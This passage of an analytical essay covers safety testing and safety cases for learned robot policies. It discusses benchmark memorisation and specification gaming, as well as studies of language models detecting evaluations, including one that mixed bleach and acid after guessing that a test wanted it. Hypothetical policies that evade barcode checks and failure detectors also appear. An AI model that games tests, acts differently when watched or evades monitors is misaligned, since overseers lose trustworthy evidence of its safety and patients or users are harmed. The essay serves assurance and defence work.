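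Policy updates make this harder. If the maker retrains the policy every month, 100 robots collect only about 73,000 hours with each version. Even if no harm occurs in those hours, they give an upper bound of 41 harmful events per million hours. This arithmetic illustrates the scale of the problem, but engineers grade safety functions differently, assigning performance levels based largely on the calculated failure rates of their parts.

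The betting method can't reduce these numbers, even with a perfect simulator. Let y be 1 for harm and 0 otherwise, and let μ be the claimed rate of harm. The stake can't go below −1/(1 − μ), or a harmful trial would leave the bettor in debt. At that limit, each harmless trial multiplies the bettor's money by 1/(1 − μ), and it reaches 20 units when (1 − μ)ⁿ = 1/20. Solving for μ gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n) again, or about 3/n.

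Simulation is much faster than real trials. Kadian and colleagues' real trials took 40.5 hours, and the simulated versions took less than a minute. At that ratio, a computer could simulate 3 million hours of operation in about seven weeks. But the resulting bound on the rate of harm would apply only to the simulated robot. To apply it to the real one, the maker would have to show that the simulated rate of harm matches the real one to within about one event per million hours, and checking that directly would take millions of real hours. If the simulator contains no people, it can't be used to estimate how often the robot would injure someone, because no injuries can occur in it.

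### What simulation does better

Simulation is still the best place to look for many dangers. A tester can have a simulated child run in front of the robot, drop a load above someone's head, or disable a sensor at each of a thousand moments during a movement. These tests would be too dangerous with real people, and repeating them with dummies would be slow and damage robots.

A simulator also records every object's exact position. In the drawer experiment, this record revealed the extra failures involving the wrong object before anyone used a real arm.

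Simulated runs are also repeatable. A tester can replay a near miss with the same starting state and random numbers, change only the robot's speed or the person's path, and see which change causes a collision. With a physical robot, some of the difference between two runs would come from chance.

A harmful run in simulation therefore deserves more weight than a harmless one. It gives the tester a specific situation to recreate on hardware, with a dummy in place of a person, and a few real trials may be enough to confirm the harm or trace it to a simulator error. Simulation can also help testers choose what to focus on when they can run only a few real trials. In the comparison of three simulators, unfamiliar objects reduced real success the most, followed by changes in layout. REALM showed the same order, so a tester who relied on it would have concentrated the real trials on unfamiliar objects,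 while one who relied on VLA-Arena would have tested layout changes first.

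## Can a robot be fitted to the test instead of the job?

Even a test on real hardware can mislead if the robot fits the test better than the job. The policy may have memorised the test's layouts, the maker may have tuned the product to a published procedure, or the system may behave differently when it detects signs of a test. Memorisation is best documented in simulated robots, tuning in cars, and test recognition in language models.

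### Memorised layouts

Many vision-language-action models succeed in more than 90% of runs on LIBERO, the benchmark their developers use most. But LIBERO tests a policy on the same tasks it trained on, with the same instruction, objects, background and success check. The objects' starting positions differ too little for a person to see. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, therefore built a version with larger changes. They altered the objects' colour, texture and size, moved the objects, reworded the instruction, set a different task, or changed the background. They tested OpenVLA, pi0 and pi0.5, with 50 runs per task.

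When the objects moved or the task changed, success fell to zero or close to it in most cases. The main exception was pi0.5, which still succeeded in 38% of runs on one group of tasks after the objects moved, where the other two models never succeeded. The other changes reduced success less, so the "0.0%" in the paper's abstract doesn't apply to every condition.

This is the pattern one would expect from a policy that replays memorised motions. A replayed motion still works if the bottle is a different colour or the instruction is reworded. As *APT* (2026) points out, it fails if objects swap places or the instruction names a different object. In examples from Zhou and colleagues, a model told to pick up the salad dressing picked up a can of alphabet soup that stood in the dressing's place. With the dressing gone, it grasped at the air, and when the instruction was "xxx", it made nearly the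 same motion as before. These examples come without counts, but they fit the measured results.

A policy that ignores its instructions can look robust in a test that only rewords them. In *Colosseum V2* (2026), rewording the instructions for two-armed tasks cut the success rate of one policy, pi0.5, by 63.6% relative to its normal level. The same change cut the success rate of another policy, ACT, by less than 1%, probably because ACT was ignoring the instructions.

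*Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) tested the shortcut more directly by training a policy on every object and every table region, but leaving out some pairings of the two. The policy succeeded in 44% of runs with familiar pairings and in none with new ones. The policies in these experiments could still grasp competently, but they often failed to choose the object named in the instruction. When objects could appear anywhere, ten times as many demonstrations brought no meaningful improvement.

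Losses are smaller on LIBERO-Plus, which changes seven things, including the camera position, lighting and sensor noise. According to *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), rewording the instructions lowered pi0.5's score by 10.4 percentage points, and sensor noise lowered pi0's by 14.8 points. The paper's own model handled rewording well but lost 21.3 points when the layout changed. Developers still report scores on the original LIBERO. *GeoMem-VLA* (2026) reports 99.6% to 99.8% on three of its four groups of tasks and describes these scores as near the ceiling.

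Memorising the layouts counts as specification gaming because the robot passes without the ability the test was meant to measure. In a real kitchen, such a robot might reach for where the cup stood during training, even if someone's hand is there now.

### Products tuned to a published procedure

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-documented case of a machine built to pass its approval test. Their software detected the laboratory emissions test and kept the exhaust within the limits there, but not in ordinary driving. Road measurements revealed the difference in the years before the scandal broke in 2015, and the European Union later added road testing to its approval procedure. Because people designed this software, the case is evidence about makers' incentives and the weakness of a predictable test, not about machine learning.

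The scandal involved several cases, and Seiniger's *Automatic Braking Systems and Blind Spot as Examples for New Approaches* describes some as optimisation for the test and others as a breach of the rules. Seiniger, of Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, blames traditional approval rules for prescribing a few exact tests and requiring nothing for the conditions between them. This was reasonable for simple mechanical parts, because a car body that survives the hardest collision will normally survive a milder one. But software can pass the hardest test and fail an easier one that isn't on the list.

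A robot maker could fit a product to a test without writing software that recognises the test. Suppose an approval test uses a standard dummy in place of a person, and the robot keeps failing to stop for it. The engineers respond by adding recordings of that dummy to the training data. The robot may then stop reliably for the dummy but less reliably for someone in a long winter coat.

### Recognising that a test is under way

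Language models can often distinguish an evaluation from ordinary use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that frontier models, when asked, classify transcripts as one or the other with accuracy well above chance. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) lists cues that earlier researchers identified, such as evaluation jargon, tools for submitting an answer, and an unusually formal exchange.

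It is less clear how much awareness of being tested changes what models do. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports that one group of researchers changed how often a model acted covertly by inserting or removing reasoning about being tested. Another group found that such edits had little or no effect on the answers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A third group manipulated models' awareness of tests and found that the effects on safety-related behaviour varied between models in both size and direction. A model may also behave more safely in tests without writing that it suspects one, so reading its reasoning won't catch every case.

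For robots, the closest evidence comes from simulation. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six vision-language models on eleven tasks in which a harmless-sounding request would cause harm because of something in the scene. In one, a robot is asked to combine two bottles to make a buffer solution, but the bottles contain bleach and hydrochloric acid. In the simplest setting, the model answered a chat question about an imagined robot. In the most realistic one, it controlled a simulated arm with commands such as "pick" and "pour". The rate of unsafe actions was 14% in chat and 47% with the simulated arm. The increase came from the three open-weight models, while the three closed ones showed no measurable change. A chat test would therefore have poorly predicted how some of these models control a robot, whether or not they noticed the test.

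In early versions, models that met a hazard straight away often suspected they were being tested, so Alt put one or two ordinary tasks before each dangerous one. The models still showed suspicion in some hazardous runs with visible reasoning: 19% of those where they gave a single answer and 6% of those where they acted step by step. Most of these cases came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the runs where it showed suspicion and 39% of the runs where it didn't.

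That comparison doesn't establish that suspicion made the model safer. Suspicion was more common in the single-answer settings, where unsafe actions were rarer anyway. Even if suspicion had no effect, the average rates for all six models would produce a gap of about 5 points, and DeepSeek's unsafe rate varied more between settings than the average did. Suspicion doesn't always lead to caution either. In one run, DeepSeek's reasoning called the environment a simulated evaluation and guessed that the evaluation "probably wants the pour done", and DeepSeek then mixed the bleach and acid.

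No published experiment appears to have shown a physical robot behaving differently because its model detected a test. The risk is plausible, since selection alone led the digital organisms to "play dead" in their test environment. A tester could check for this without reading the model's reasoning by leaving the measuring equipment in view for half the trials, hiding it for the rest, and comparing the robot's behaviour.

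### How automated-vehicle rules respond

Regulators of automated vehicles now rely less on a fixed list of tests. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum in Geneva voted for the first global rules for fully automated driving. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes the main parts:

- The maker runs a safety management system that covers development, production and use, and that outsiders audit.
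- The maker tests the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on the road, and has to show that each method is credible.
- The maker submits a safety case.
- After sale, the maker monitors the vehicles and reports serious occurrences.

The maker must show that the automated driving system is at least as safe as a competent human driver (Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026)). According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts depend more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. A vehicle tuned to pass the track test would still have to perform on the road, and reports from service could contradict the results of both.

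The forum placed the same rules under two international agreements. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that countries in the 1958 agreement accept each other's approvals. The 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, doesn't require this. The version under the 1958 agreement, draft UN Regulation No. 185, isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July and gave them six months to object. The regulation will take effect in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object, which means at least 13 of 62. Connected Automated Driving's July forecast that it would take effect in about a month was therefore too early.

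UN rules for driver assistance already use a similar idea. Seiniger describes the regulation on emergency braking for heavy vehicles, which requires the heaviest ones to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at any closing speed up to 70 km/h on a dry, straight road in good light. Examiners always test a few set speeds and may also test others within the range. Outside these conditions, the system may perform worse, but it must not switch off or "unreasonably switch the control strategy".

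Seiniger proposes a way to detect such a switch. If the brakes reach a deceleration a after a build-up time t_b, and braking starts when T seconds remain before impact, the highest speed at which the vehicle avoids a collision is about

v = 2a(T − t_b/2).

As long as the system starts braking at the same time to collision, T, the highest speed at which it can avoid a collision, v, is proportional to its deceleration, a. Suppose a lorry avoids collisions up to 70 km/h on a dry road, where it can brake at 7 m/s². On a wet road that halves the deceleration, it should avoid them up to 35 km/h. If it avoids them only up to 20 km/h, it began braking about 0.6 seconds later than on the dry road, and the maker has to explain why.

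### What could carry over to robots

This check would suit mobile robots well. A tester could measure when the robot starts to brake for the standard dummy, then repeat the test on a slippery floor or with a dummy in different clothes. A robot may need more room to stop on a slippery floor, but if it brakes later for the dummy in different clothes, the engineers have probably fitted its detection to the standard one.

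The audit would also carry over easily. An auditor could ask whether scenes from the test are in the training data, which reward model scored the policy, and whether the version on sale is the one that passed. This can reveal fitting to the test that no single trial would show, although it doesn't measure the robot's behaviour.

There is no exact equivalent of a road test for home robots. Cars share public roads and traffic rules, and regulators can compare them with a competent driver. A home robot works in private rooms that all differ, and there is no agreed standard for a competent household helper. Assessors could test robots in borrowed homes or rearrange a test flat between trials, which is at least cheaper than rebuilding a road junction. But most robot makers can declare conformity themselves, so often no authority could order these trials before sale.

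Monitoring in service is the part I would most want to copy, because a maker can't tune a robot to a test that consists of its ordinary work. Its effectiveness depends on what makers must report. A collision between cars usually leaves damage and a witness, but a robot that opens the wrong drawer leaves nothing to report. If makers had to report only injuries, this kind of gaming would go undetected. They could also log how often the safety layer intervenes and how far from people the robot starts to slow down, then compare these figures with the test results. These logs needn't include video, which would help protect privacy in rooms such as bedrooms.

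### Surprise and repeatability

Makers reasonably want a repeatable test so that they know what to build, can reproduce a failure before fixing it, and can contest a wrong verdict. Countries that accept each other's approvals also need different laboratories to reach the same result.

Choosing test scenes at random makes it harder to fit a robot to the test, but it also makes verdicts less consistent. Suppose a robot fails in 2% of possible scenes, and a laboratory tests it in ten random scenes and allows no failures. The robot has an 18% chance of failing the test, and two laboratories that test it independently will disagree about 30% of the time. Using the same ten published scenes every time would produce consistent verdicts, but a maker could fix the robot's failures in those scenes and leave its other failures uncorrected.

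The same tension appears in discussions of how to apply the UN rules. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from an engineering association, would let an assessor identify scenarios missing from the maker's evidence and request more tests, but "under agreed upon protocols". Under another SAE proposal, the authority's own tests would check whether the maker's results are accurate, except for real-world tests that nobody can replicate precisely. Checking accuracy would not detect fitting, because a vehicle tuned to a scenario will pass it again for the authority. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a further proposal would have the maker repeat any test that the vehicle seems to fail. If the results differ, the two sides would discuss the discrepancy. This would protect the maker from a faulty test, but the maker would also learn exactly which scenario to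 train on.

A test can be repeatable even if the maker can't predict it. For blind-spot warning systems on lorries, Seiniger describes a procedure in which a person drives a turn in their own way while instruments record the path. A driving robot then replays that path exactly, with a robotic bicycle dummy on a collision course.

An assessor could do the same with a household robot. The published rules would specify the range of layouts, objects and instructions, and the number of failures allowed. The assessor would draw the test scenes from this range only after the maker had submitted the final policy, and would record every position so that the maker could rebuild any scene the robot failed. If the maker then retrained the policy, the assessor would draw new scenes, because success on the old ones might show only that the robot had memorised them.

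Seiniger warns that open-ended tests require more trials and more expertise from examiners, who might also choose easy conditions. European vehicle rules address this risk by letting authorities in other countries retest an approved model under conditions they choose. Retests would help with robots too, but they should vary the dummy as well as the layout, because a robot fitted to one dummy will pass in every laboratory that uses it.

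## How does a safety case argue that gaming is under control?

A safety case is a written explanation of why a robot's test results, together with everything else known about the machine, make it safe enough for its job. Someone has to explain this before a hospital or factory uses the robot, because a test on unseen scenes shows only how the robot behaved in those scenes. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025), engineers developed the idea after disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

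*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three basic parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a test result. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. A safety case also states the conditions under which the claim holds. In Hawkins's example, the top claim is that an insulin pump is adequately safe for routine use. The design document specifies the pump, the user guide defines routine use, and official guidance defines "adequately safe" as having every risk as low as reasonably practicable. The argument then addresses each hazard in turn: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection.

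A checklist has no argument connecting evidence to a safety claim, and a benchmark score is only one piece of evidence. For example, a policy's 95% task completion rate supports a claim about injuries only if an argument connects task success to injuries.

Hawkins distinguishes two ways to challenge a claim. A rebuttal is evidence that the claim is false, such as the record of a failure that the maker called impossible. An undercutting challenge shows that the evidence doesn't support the claim, which may still be true. Gaming usually leads to an undercutting challenge. The reversing Roomba's log of bumper contacts was accurate, but it couldn't show whether the robot was hitting the furniture.

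### AMLAS, stage by stage

The best-known method for building such an argument about a learned component is AMLAS, from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson et al., 2021) divides the work into six stages. Each stage produces part of the argument from a standard pattern, and developers may have to return to an earlier stage if a result is bad.

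In stage 1, engineers decide which of the system's safety requirements the learned component has to meet. For example, a car's detector might have to identify pedestrians on or close to a crossing from 50 metres away. AMLAS assumes that these requirements are correct, so engineers have to justify them in the safety case for the whole system.

Stage 2 turns the safety requirements into measurable ones. For example, the box that the detector draws around a pedestrian might have to be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits. This limit is a proxy for the original safety requirement. Hawkins and colleagues warn that relying too much on a single measure tends to produce systems that meet their acceptance criteria but "exhibit unintended behaviour", which is close to a definition of gaming. They require developers to set robustness requirements as well as performance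 ones.

In Stage 3, developers have to show that their data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. One system for detecting kidney failure, for instance, learned from unbalanced data, in which 93.6% of the records were from male patients. A separate team collects verification data that is meant to break the model and keeps that data hidden from the developers.

In stage 4, the developers train several candidates, log their decisions and choose a model using internal tests. In stage 5, they verify the model against the hidden data. In stage 6, they install it in the full system and test it there. This process produces a lot of documentation. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency braking system, counts 34 pieces of safety evidence.

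Hidden test data makes it harder to fit a model to the test. AMLAS offers less protection against a wrong requirement, because no stage after the first checks whether the requirement is right.

### What changes for reinforcement learning

AMLAS mainly addresses models that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples. A robot that learns by reinforcement generates its own data by acting, so nobody can inspect the data set beforehand. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes AMLAS-RL, which replaces the three data sets of stage 3 with three plans, for training, internal testing and verification. The developers can't see the verification plan. The reward function goes into the development log, and the teams treat a rising reward only as a sign that the robot is learning. Because a single action is rarely safe or unsafe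 alone, the requirements and the error log have to cover sequences of actions.

The method was demonstrated on a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach a goal before its energy ran out, limit its time in unsafe zones, and avoid an obstacle. After training, the development team ran 1,000 trials. The verification team then ran 500 trials with random positions and 250 that started close to the obstacle. They also built a simplified probabilistic model from 5,000 more trials and checked it with software.

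| | Requirement | Internal test | Random verification | Start near obstacle | Simplified model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal in time | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average timesteps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle failed two requirements when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise returning to stage 3. This is how the process should work, although the evidence on the first requirement is weak. The 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points for the internal test and 6 for the trials near the obstacle, so neither result shows whether the true success rate is above or below 60%.

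### Would these tests catch a bad reward?

The demonstration's reward gives credit for progress towards the goal and subtracts penalties for time in unsafe zones and for collisions. As printed, the penalties are already negative, so subtracting them would add 0.1 to the reward for each timestep in an unsafe zone and 10 for hitting the obstacle. This is presumably a misprint, since the trained vehicle rarely crashed. If the software had contained the same mistake, a vehicle could have received a reward of 50 by parking in an unsafe zone for a full training episode of 500 timesteps. The internal test would have caught this, because it records arrivals and time in unsafe zones without using the reward.

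A less obvious fault could pass the tests. The safety requirement limits each mission to 20 timesteps in unsafe zones, but the tests measure the average over missions. The penalty in the reward is the same for every timestep in these zones, even beyond the twentieth. A policy could therefore spend 46 timesteps in the zones on a third of its missions and none on the rest, and still pass with an average of about 15. The team could detect this by counting the missions that exceeded 20 timesteps, using data it already records.

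Imrie and colleagues mention a vehicle that learns always to drive in reverse, which might endanger its cargo. None of the three requirements covers direction, so this vehicle could pass stages 4 and 5. The researchers expect to look for such behaviour in stage 6, when the vehicle makes complete deliveries. But the log they describe mainly records crashes and entries into unsafe zones, and a vehicle that reverses skilfully may have few of either, so someone would have to check the cargo. The demonstration stopped before stage 6, and a version on a physical robot is still planned.

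### A fragment for a hospital store robot

In an invented example, a mobile robot fetches boxed medicines from a hospital store and takes them to the wards. The safety case's top claim is that the robot does not deliver a wrong item in a way that leads to harm. The stated conditions are one model of robot, one version of its policy, one store, 200 deliveries a day, and trained staff who check each item on arrival.

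**The requirement captures the harm.** No robot is perfect, so the claim needs a tolerable failure rate. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) shows how this works for a learned detector that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a restricted area. The safety assessment allows the warning to be lost at a rate of 10⁻³ per flight hour. Engineers derive a limit on missed signs from that rate, and Pai then derives how often the network may miss a sign in a single image.

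Suppose the hospital tolerates one harmful delivery in ten years, which is one in 730,000 deliveries. If staff catch 90% of wrong deliveries and one in ten of the rest would harm a patient, one wrong delivery in 100 causes harm. The robot may therefore make one wrong delivery in 7,300, or ten a year. If a barcode check stops 99% of wrong picks, the policy may pick the wrong item once in 73 attempts. About 220 test fetches without a wrong pick would support that rate at 95% confidence, whereas demonstrating the harm rate directly at the same confidence would take about 2.2 million harmless deliveries.

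The evidence for this sub-claim is a hazard analysis by pharmacists and nurses, together with records of past mix-ups. The sub-claim would fail if a robot could bring the right medicine and still cause harm, by bringing an expired box or two boxes instead of one. The safety case therefore defines a wrong item by product, strength, quantity, expiry date and destination. It also needs a separate limit on urgent items that never arrive, or the robot could meet the requirement by refusing difficult requests.

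**The training signal does not favour wrong items.** The maker supports this claim with the pre-training check from the drawer experiment, which compares the reward for wrong-object attempts with the reward for the attempts they might replace. The objection is that the test pairs were too easy, because a reward model may distinguish a bandage from a syringe but give the same score to two strengths of the same drug. The maker can reply by repeating the check with look-alike boxes and reporting the result for the worst pair as well as the average. If the model can't tell the worst pair apart, the maker has to change the reward.

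**The tests measure the item independently.** The evidence is a set of trials in which a tester who took no part in training identifies each delivered item with a separate reader. This could fail if the reader and the robot rely on the same label, because both will misidentify the item if someone mislabeled its box when it arrived at the store. To catch such errors, the tester can open a sample of boxes and read the packs inside.

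**A barcode check blocks release.** A separate controller keeps the delivery compartment locked until the barcode matches the order. Since the hospital relies on this lock to prevent injury, the maker treats it as a safety function. As evidence, the maker provides fault tests and a miss rate measured by deliberately putting wrong items in the compartment. But the 99% detection rate holds only for wrong items like those in the test. If the policy earned reward for a successful scan, it could learn to scan the right box and then pick up the one next to it. At the permitted error rate, the robot makes about 1,000 wrong picks a year. If the check missed half of them instead of 1%, it would release about 500 wrong items, and about five would cause harm.

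To answer this objection, the maker can scan the item inside the closed compartment and give no reward for the scan. The tester should also repeat the miss-rate test with the wrong items the trained policy picks, because multiplying the layers' rates is valid only if each rate applies to the errors that reach that layer.

### Do authors look only for good news?

People who write a safety case want to show that the system is safe, so confirmation bias may lead them to collect supporting evidence and overlook the rest. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson is the best-known critic of safety cases on these grounds. In a 2014 mailing-list post, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, she argued that a required process avoids the problem because the maker doesn't choose what to show the regulator. According to Hawkins, she also objects that makers often write the case after they have finished the design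 and that they treat it as paperwork.

Both sides cite the inquiry into the 2006 loss of a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan. The MIT Energy Initiative's *risk management in the oil and gas industry* says the inquiry's report called the use of safety cases a major contributor to the accident. Hawkins quotes the report's conclusion that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have saved the aircraft. Both can be true, because a careless safety case can give false reassurance about a danger that a careful one would have found. A single accident can't show which approach fails more often.

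Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who support safety cases, accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk but reject the premise that makers write the case only at the end of development. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research showing that producing a case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a reply to Leveson on the mailing list, disagrees, based on one engineer's experience rather than measurement. The engineer knows companies that present the same case for the same equipment under both kinds of regime, and sees no systematic bias.

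Leveson's remedy has a particular weakness against gaming, because a fixed process also tells the maker what the test will be.

Letting the developer choose the evidence is also risky, even when the developer is honest. Suppose a developer trains ten policies that each pick the wrong item 5% of the time, and tests each one 50 times. Any one policy has an 8% chance of a perfect record, but the chance that at least one of the ten has a perfect record is 55%. The developer may believe that a policy with a perfect record is better than the others. A safety case that included only that policy's 50 clean trials would be accurate but badly misleading, because the policy has the same 5% error rate as the rest.

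Hawkins tries to counter the bias by building the argument around doubts. After writing each level of claims, the writer of the safety case looks for challenges to them before going further. An independent reviewer then examines the case. In the example of the ten policies, the reviewer would need the results for all ten, plus fresh trials of the chosen one. Review is much weaker if the maker decides which records the reviewer sees.

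### Updates and incidents after approval

The hospital robot's safety case covers one version of its policy. Lee and colleagues point out that a supplier may update an AI model outside the control of the company whose product uses it. A robot maker that builds on a supplier's model therefore needs a fixed copy, or at least a way to keep updates off its robots until someone has assessed them.

A robot that keeps learning on the wards can be trained by a different reward signal from the one its maker checked before approval. For example, if it earns reward whenever a nurse taps "received", it gets full credit for a wrong item that a busy nurse accepts. The EU's category of self-evolving safety components wouldn't cover a policy that only chooses which box to fetch.

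Injury reports would reveal such a change slowly, because the hospital expects only one harmful delivery in ten years. The barcode log would reveal it sooner. At the permitted rate, the check should block about 2.7 wrong picks a day. If it blocks eight a day for a month, the policy no longer meets its requirement, even if nobody has been harmed.

A fall in blocked picks is harder to interpret, because the policy may have improved or it may have learned to get wrong boxes past the scanner. Staff have to check released items by hand to tell which. About 22,000 checks without an error would show that the robot releases no more than one wrong item in 7,300. If staff checked every delivery, this would take about three and a half months.

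### Failure detectors and their guarantees

A robot can also carry a detector that raises an alarm during a failing attempt, and Wan and colleagues describe several. SAFE computes a failure score from a vision-language-action model's internal signals. Sentinel checks the planned motion for erratic changes and uses a vision-language model to check whether the task is progressing. FAILDetect learns only from successful attempts and flags departures from them.

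These detectors are better suited to catching a robot that hesitates or fumbles than one that games its specification. If a policy has learned to fetch the wrong box smoothly, its internal signals may look the same as in a successful attempt. The statistical guarantees of SAFE and FAILDetect also limit only how often the detector interrupts a good attempt, not how many failures it misses.

An engineer can calibrate a detector to limit missed failures instead. Suppose the engineer records the alarm scores of 99 wrong-item fetches and sets the alarm to sound at the fifth-lowest score or above. If the next wrong fetch comes from the same source as those 99, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100. The alarm therefore has a 5% chance of missing it, however good or bad the detector is. This method is called conformal prediction, and the condition that new cases come from the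 same source as the old ones is called exchangeability.

Training the policy against the detector breaks that condition. In the formula from the drawer experiment, training multiplies the probability of an execution with reward r by exp(r/β). Suppose 10% of fetches are wrong, the detector misses 5% of those, and it never interrupts a correct fetch. If the developer subtracts 3β from the reward for each alarm, and the reward is otherwise the same for every fetch, training multiplies the probability of a detected wrong fetch by e⁻³, or about 0.05, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

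| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct fetches | 90% | 98.93% |
| Wrong fetches with an alarm | 9.5% | 0.52% |
| Wrong fetches without an alarm | 0.5% | 0.55% |
| Share of wrong fetches that the detector misses | 5% | 51% |

Training has greatly reduced the number of wrong fetches, but it has removed only those the detector could already catch. An operator who saw alarms on 0.52% of fetches and still assumed that the detector misses 5% of wrong fetches would estimate that 0.03% of fetches were wrong and undetected. The true figure is 20 times as high. In real training, the robot may also learn new ways to avoid an alarm.

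Wan and colleagues note that the guarantee can fail even without training against the detector. Selecting attempts by the detector's own scores is enough, because the selected attempts no longer come from the same source as the calibration set. The guarantee for methods that recalibrate continuously holds only in the long run, not for a limited number of attempts. The engineer could instead recalibrate after every update, but if 1% of fetches are wrong, collecting another 99 wrong ones takes about 9,900 fetches, or seven weeks of deliveries. Keeping one detector out of training takes less work, though the engineer must still check its calibration whenever the policy changes.

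### Is it enough to reassess what changed?

Repeating the whole assessment after each update would be slow and expensive. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, propose measuring how far a robot has moved from the state in which it gained approval, and repeating the full evaluation only when it has moved too far. They write the distance as

Δ(t) = the smallest distance between S(t) and any point in B,

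where S(t) is the system's state at time t and B is the approved region. If the hospital approved wrong-pick rates up to 1.4% and the robot now has a rate of 2%, it is 0.6 percentage points outside the region. In practice, Δ is a set of such measurements covering the model, its abilities, its performance at work and its surroundings. For systems that go on learning, they suggest approving a range of changes in advance, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for some medical software.

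Measuring from a fixed baseline catches small increases that add up. If each monthly update adds 0.1 percentage points to the wrong-pick rate and the tolerance is 0.5 points, every update would pass a comparison with the previous version, but the sixth would fail a comparison with the approved version.

Eide and Holt are also wary of better scores, which may reflect gaming of the measure, easier tasks, or decline in something nobody is monitoring. The robot's permissions therefore shrink automatically after a confirmed decline but expand only after people have reviewed the evidence. Any confirmed failure that led to a reassessment becomes a compulsory test in the next reassessment.

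But the distance depends on what the operator measures. A monitor that recorded only success would have shown an improvement in the arm trained against Robometer, and nothing would have triggered a full evaluation of the wrong-drawer problem. Eide and Holt acknowledge that they have no empirical validation, no calibrated thresholds and no complete definition of the distance. Their company develops governance tools for autonomous systems, so they have a commercial interest in the approach.

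A simpler version would reopen only the parts of the safety case that a change affects. For the hospital robot, that might look like this:

| Change | Requirement | Training signal | Independent tests | Barcode check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New scanner, with no change to the policy | Keep | Keep | Keep | Repeat |
| New medicine in a familiar-looking box | Review | Repeat with the new pair | Repeat with the new pair | Repeat with the new pair |
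| Deliveries to a children's ward begin | Review, since errors may do more harm | Keep | Compare with any stricter limit | Compare with any stricter limit |
| Policy retrained with the same reward | Keep | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |

This saves work when the maker changes a separate part, such as the scanner. It saves much less when the maker retrains the policy, because training can alter the robot's response to any request. The barcode check needs new evidence even though the scanner is unchanged, because its miss rate depends on which wrong boxes the new policy picks and how the robot holds them.
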